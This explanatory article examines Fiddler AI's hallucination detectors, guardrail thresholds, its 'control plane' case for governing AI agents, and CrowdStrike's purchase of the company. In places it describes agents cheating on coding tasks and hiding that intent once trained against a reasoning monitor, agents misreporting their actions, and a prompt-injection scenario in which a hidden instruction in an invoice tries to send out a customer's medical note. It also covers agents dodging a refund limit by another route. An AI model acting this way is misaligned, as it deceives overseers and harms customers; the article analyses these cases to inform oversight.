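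Most of the detectors did worst on FaithBench, one of the four sets, which uses articles chosen because existing detectors disagreed about their summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) had found that every detector scored near 50%. Tamber and colleagues left out the ambiguous cases, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%. Its score rose to 84.0% when they showed it nine other summaries of the same article with people's corrections. An insurer with a fixed set of policy documents could do something similar if its staff graded enough answers about each document.

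Later results are better for small models. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters, and report that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over 12 tasks. Like Fiddler, they were testing their own model, but they name the datasets. Accuracy in their tests depended heavily on the material. GPT-4o scored 62.3 on one set of news summaries and 86.9 on another task. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 in its reasoning mode, compared with 76.1 for GPT-4o.

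Companies may not need a specialist model. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (October 2026) tested nine small general-purpose models as judges. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, had AUCs of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79 on three hallucination datasets. Fiddler's 0.89 falls within that range, though the datasets may differ. A company could run a model of this size on its own computers and keep its data there.

Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the tests. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed both a benchmark's original labels and the judgments of leading language models. The researchers concluded that fixed labels are a limited way to evaluate hallucination detectors.

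Fiddler's small models have a known weakness on unfamiliar material. The company now offers "Dynamic Model Escalation", which sends a safety check to a larger general-purpose model when the input lies outside the small model's training domain. This design is sensible, and it implies that the small models are not always the most accurate choice.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when bad answers are rare. Suppose an insurer's chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 2% are unfaithful. A detector catches 90% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones.

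- Of the 2,000 unfaithful answers, it flags 1,800 and misses 200.
- Of the 98,000 faithful answers, it flags 4,900.

It flags 6,700 answers, of which only 1,800, or 27%, are unfaithful. The detector could still be worth having. If the insurer blocked every flagged answer, unfaithful answers would fall from 2% to about 0.2% of those customers see, but customers would also miss 4,900 good answers.

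This problem doesn't show up in Fiddler's benchmark because the company used equal numbers of good and bad examples. On such a test, the detector in this example would have an F1 of 0.92, well above the 0.84 Fiddler reports for faithfulness. A detector could score 0.84, for example, by catching 84% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flagging 16% of faithful ones. At those rates, the insurer would get 17,360 flags, about 10% of them correct.

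The insurer can change the balance by moving the threshold. A higher threshold makes the faithfulness check stricter because more answers fall below it. The rates in this table are invented, except in the middle row, which repeats the example.

| Threshold | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Unfaithful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,400 (70%) | 980 (1%) | 59% | 600 |
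| 0.5 | 1,800 (90%) | 4,900 (5%) | 27% | 200 |
| 0.7 | 1,940 (97%) | 14,700 (15%) | 12% | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches 140 more unfaithful answers but also flags 9,800 more good ones. That might be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot try again, but probably not if it sends the customer to a call centre. Fiddler advises its customers to tune the threshold on labelled examples, much as developers had to do with the Auditor. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) found the same conflict in products from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, which often became less useful as their security got stronger. The paper comes from researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail.

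### Faithful to the wrong document

No threshold helps when the application fetches the wrong document. Suppose the insurer raised the excess on flood claims, the part the customer pays, from $500 to $1,000 in January, but last year's policy is still in its database. A customer asks about the excess, the application fetches the old policy, and the chatbot answers "$500". The answer matches the document, so even a perfect faithfulness model would give it a high score, and the guardrail would let it through.

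If the language model had given the correct figure of $1,000, the same check would have flagged it, because the old policy contradicts that figure. Fiddler's faithfulness model measures agreement with whatever text the application supplies, although Fiddler describes it as a test of the "accuracy and reliability" of facts. The insurer still needs someone to remove old policies from the database.

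## Why does Gade now say that observability is not enough?

In July 2025 Gade offered observability as the way to make agents reliable. By January 2026 he was writing that observability is necessary but doesn't give a company control. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often using outside tools such as a database or a payment service. A chatbot that gives the wrong excess on a flood claim misinforms the customer, but an agent might go on to pay the wrong amount.

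### Observing agents

Gade wrote two posts in July 2025 with his colleagues Kirti Dewan and Karen He. Fiddler's *Agentic Observability Starts in Development* uses the example of a trip from New York to Paris, in which separate agents book the flight, hotel and car. When the booking fails, ordinary monitoring shows a vague error from an outside service. The real cause may be an earlier mistake, such as the flight agent misreading the available seats or the car agent using old dates.

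Their remedy is a record with several levels. A session covers everything the agents did for one user. A trace records one task in that session, and each span records a single step of the task, such as a call to an airline's booking system. An engineer can start from a failed session and work down to the faulty span.

Two open-source foundations describe the same need. AAIF's *Agent observability* warns that a run can finish without an error even though the agent called the wrong tool or used stale data. CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026) also describes repeated tool calls, unexplained jumps in cost, and agents that report doing things they didn't do.

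The second post, Fiddler's *Anatomy of an Agent*, divides an agent's work into thought, action, execution, reflection and alignment. Guardrails or a person can intervene at the alignment stage. Gade's 2025 idea of observability therefore already included stopping an agent, and the first post called observability "a control layer". He had also listed protection as a separate task in his 2024 Machinecon talk. The change in 2026 was partly in vocabulary, since he stopped counting enforcement as part of observability and made it the centre of his argument.

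### The control plane essay

Gade and Amit Paka published "The Control Plane Moment for AI" on Fiddler's blog on 27 January 2026. The post announced a $30 million Series C funding round, which brought the company's total funding to $100 million. In networking, the control plane determines where traffic may go, while other parts of the system carry it. Gade uses the term for a single layer that records and evaluates what all of a company's AI agents do and enforces rules on them.

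The essay begins with the claim that agents are "distributed systems wearing a prompt". A distributed system is software whose parts run on different computers and communicate over a network, so one part can fail while the rest keep running. Agents can also fail in part, and a language model decides how to respond to each failure.

Suppose a customer pays the insurer $1,200 a year for car insurance, cancels after nine months and asks for the unused $300. The agent has to look up the policy, read the refund rules, calculate the amount, call the payment service and write to the customer. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only that the service did not reply, so it tries again, and the customer receives $600 instead of $300. Each step was reasonable given what the agent knew. Gade and Paka write that in such systems plausibility "is a failure mode".

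An agent is also more likely to make a mistake on a longer task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

A trace of the refund would show both payments but would not have prevented the second. The essay's main argument is that tracing shows what happened, but somebody still has to decide what "should be allowed to happen". The company must therefore apply its rules while the agent is running, before a step takes effect. A rule allowing one refund per cancelled policy would have blocked the second payment.

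The argument is sound, and it matters more for agents than for chatbots. A company can correct a chatbot's wrong answer the next day, though the customer may already have relied on it. Recovering a payment an agent sent or a file it deleted is usually harder.

### Four forms of control

Gade and Paka say that companies need four forms of control over agents. In the refund case, they would work roughly as follows.

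- Causal control means being able to reconstruct the chain of decisions and calls. The insurer can see that the agent called the payment service twice and that the first call had received no reply.
- Policy control means enforcing rules during the task. The software blocks a second refund on the same policy and sends any refund above $1,000 to a clerk.
- Measurement control means evaluating the agent continuously and checking the evaluations themselves. The insurer scores whether refunds match the policy terms, and has staff grade a sample to find out whether the scores are right.
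- Economic control means limiting what the agent spends. If the payment service is down all night, the agent stops after three attempts and doesn't keep paying for model calls until morning.

Only policy control and economic control can stop the agent directly. Causal control and measurement control are what Gade used to call observability, so the essay's own list blurs its sharp distinction between observing and controlling.

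Policy control also works much better for some rules than for others. Ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeds $1,000 and will get it right every time. Enforcing a rule against unfaithful answers requires a model to judge each answer, and that model is subject to the same errors as guardrails. Even an exact rule can permit a wrong action. If the agent reads the start date from an old record and calculates a refund of $900, the refund is $600 too high but still under the limit.

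### The Trust Tax

Fiddler's essay uses "Trust Tax" to mean the burden on companies that lack a control plane. (The "Evaluation Trust Tax" in Fiddler's cost calculator covers only the bill for outside judges.) The tax usually begins with an incident, such as a data leak or a mistaken tool call. Staff then review the agent's work by hand, approve its actions one at a time and improvise tests before each release. Different teams add their own logs, policy checks and incident trackers. Eventually, managers ask whether the project is worth the money.

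Gade and Paka don't estimate the tax, but it could grow. If the insurer's agent handles 2,000 refunds a week and a clerk spends five minutes checking each, the checks take 167 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs. If a rule sends only the largest 5% to the clerk, the checks take about eight hours.

To get that saving, the insurer would first have to establish that the other 1,900 refunds are safe to send without a clerk's approval. Some manual review would also remain, because Fiddler's product page, *AI Control Plane*, lists human approval for high-risk decisions as part of the design. A control plane could therefore reduce the Trust Tax, but the insurer would still pay some of it, as well as Fiddler's fee.

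### The 95% figure

The essay connects the Trust Tax to a claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. It attributes the number to an MIT report but cites a Forbes article about the report. The article's headline says that pilots fail because companies "avoid friction".

The report is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a custom AI tool as a success if users or executives said it had produced a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit.

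By that definition, 5% of organisations had succeeded with a custom tool. But while 60% had investigated such tools, only 20% had run a pilot. If the 5% all came from that 20%, the failure rate among organisations that ran pilots was 75%. Many more organisations, about 40%, reported using general-purpose chatbots successfully.

Critics objected that the sample was too small and informal to support an industry-wide failure rate, and that a pilot can be useful before it visibly affects profit. The researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews, not company accounts.

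The report also gives little support to Gade and Paka's explanation, because it attributes the disappointing results mainly to tools that don't retain feedback, adapt to their context or fit into daily work. A control plane might make an agent safer to use, but it would not make the agent retain corrections from one week to the next. The figure is weak evidence that many companies were disappointed, and even weaker evidence that a lack of control was the reason.

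### Does enforcement require a single product?

Fiddler sells a control plane, so Gade has a commercial interest in arguing that observability is not enough. The essay ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, and it links the stored record of agents' decisions to "AI's next trillion-dollar opportunity". His reply to companies that would rather combine separate tools is that each tool "addresses a symptom, but none provides system-level control".

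Some rules do need information from several tools. In a post from April 2026, Fiddler's Gade and Satish Veerapuneni cite the programmer Simon Willison's warning about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Suppose the refund agent reads a customer's medical note, opens an invoice that a stranger uploaded, and then writes an email. The invoice may contain hidden instructions to send the note elsewhere. A filter that checks only the email can't account for the invoice, so the tools have to share a record of what the agent has done.

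They can share that record without coming from the same company. Gade and Paka themselves write that the industry is converging on a common vocabulary for describing what agents do, citing OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Fiddler's product accepts data in that format and enforces rules "at the gateway you already run", which may be another company's software. Gradient Flow's *Beyond Black Boxes* recommends open standards because models and frameworks change every few months, and a company that ties its monitoring closely to one set may have to rebuild that monitoring.

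The insurer in the refund example may not have needed an AI product to prevent the double refund. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique reference to a payment and will ignore a second request with the same reference.

Gade and Paka offer Kubernetes as a precedent. This software manages programs across many servers, and it became common once companies had too many to manage by hand. But Kubernetes is open source and many companies offer versions of it, so it is a better precedent for a shared layer than for a single supplier. Gade and Paka also cite the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO, which they say call for logging and continuous oversight, but a company could meet those requirements with several products.

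A single layer may still be easier to run, particularly for a bank with hundreds of agents and a regulator asking about all of them. It also concentrates risk, because one badly written rule or outage can affect every agent. Gade and Paka don't compare companies that bought one product with companies that connected several, so the choice is still mostly about cost and convenience.

### Can a trace explain why an agent acted?

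Gade has also claimed that traces can explain agents' actions. *Anatomy of an Agent* proposes capturing agents' self-critiques to reveal "the 'why' behind actions". In its announcement of the Fiddler deal, CrowdStrike (2026) similarly promised that customers would "understand why it acted". Gade had been more cautious in April 2023, when he and his co-authors warned that a model's stated reasons can be convincing but faulty.

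A trace records events, such as which document the agent fetched and how much it paid. These records are reliable if the recording software works. A trace may also contain the model's written reasoning, which is the model's own account of what it is doing.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning included the hint. It did in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, an engineer who read the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

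Written reasoning can still help catch misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on coding tasks, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Incriminating reasoning is therefore good evidence of misbehaviour, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well.

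The models in both studies are old, and the rates may differ for current ones. A company can get better evidence about its own agent by running experiments. If the insurer suspects that a hidden instruction in an invoice caused a refund, it can run the task several times with the invoice and several times without it, using a test version of the payment service. Fiddler's first product explained fraud scores in much the same way, by changing the inputs and recording the effect. The engineer can use the trace to identify which inputs to change.

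### Failures that rules miss

Policy control also has gaps, because an agent may reach a forbidden result by a permitted route. If the insurer blocks an agent from paying a refund above $1,000, the agent might pay $1,000 and issue a voucher for the rest through a different tool. A rule has to cover every such route, and the people writing it may not think of them all.

Other failures break no rule. An agent can give up on a task too early without calling a forbidden tool or leaking any data, and its trace may look like that of an agent that tried and failed. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, made a similar point about agents that behave abnormally without breaking a rule. "Policy and log-based tools will miss this because there's no violation to catch," he said, according to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. He was promoting a product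 that looks for departures from an agent's normal behaviour.

Gade's measurement control can help detect such failures, even though it doesn't block anything. The insurer could give its agent pairs of refund requests that differ in only one detail, such as the customer's postcode, and compare the results. If the agent gives up more often on requests from some postcodes, the comparison will reveal it, though each trace looks normal by itself.

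### Lumeus and CrowdStrike

On 10 April 2026 Gade and Veerapuneni announced that Fiddler had bought Lumeus, a company that enforces rules on coding agents. These agents write software and can run commands, often with whatever access the programmer has. Lumeus worked inside programmers' tools, while Fiddler was strongest at monitoring agents after release. In the announcement, Fiddler said a control plane must cover both development and production "or it isn't a control plane at all". By that standard, Fiddler's control plane was incomplete for coding agents when Gade and Paka wrote their essay in January.

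On 3 November, CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy Fiddler. It did not disclose the price, which the Wall Street Journal put at $400 million. Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and to sell Fiddler's technology as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. In *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, Deutscher (2026) quotes Gade as saying that security and observability are converging, and that companies have to know what their agents are doing, step in when an agent strays and be able to explain why.

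The deal was still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), and no report of its completion had appeared by early December. CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the quarter ending 31 January 2027.

CrowdStrike's plans fit only part of Gade's argument. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, calls Fiddler's technology a "flight recorder" for agents, and the name Falcon Observe also emphasizes observation. CrowdStrike is adding its new AI Kill Switch, which lets a person shut down an agent, to a separate product called Falcon Guardian. Customers may therefore get observation and enforcement from two products on one platform.

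The sale may also affect Fiddler's neutrality. In its January funding announcement, Fiddler (2026) said it wanted to become the "neutral control plane" for AI systems. Its software works with agent frameworks from several suppliers, but CrowdStrike can now decide whether it continues to work equally well with competitors' products.

The reported price is four times what investors had put into Fiddler, which is good evidence that a large security company expects demand for this kind of software. Kurtz also said in November that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within its first year, according to 24/7 Wall St. That revenue came from CrowdStrike's own product, but it suggests companies are willing to pay to secure their agents.

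Neither figure measures how well Fiddler's control plane works. Companies often buy security products because they fear an incident or expect questions from a regulator, before they can know how many incidents the product will prevent. EconoTimes noted that AMD gave no performance results and named no customer using the combined system when it announced a partnership with Fiddler on 16 November. Better evidence would be the rate of mistaken payments, data leaks and other incidents before and after customers installed the control plane, along with the number of legitimate actions it blocked.
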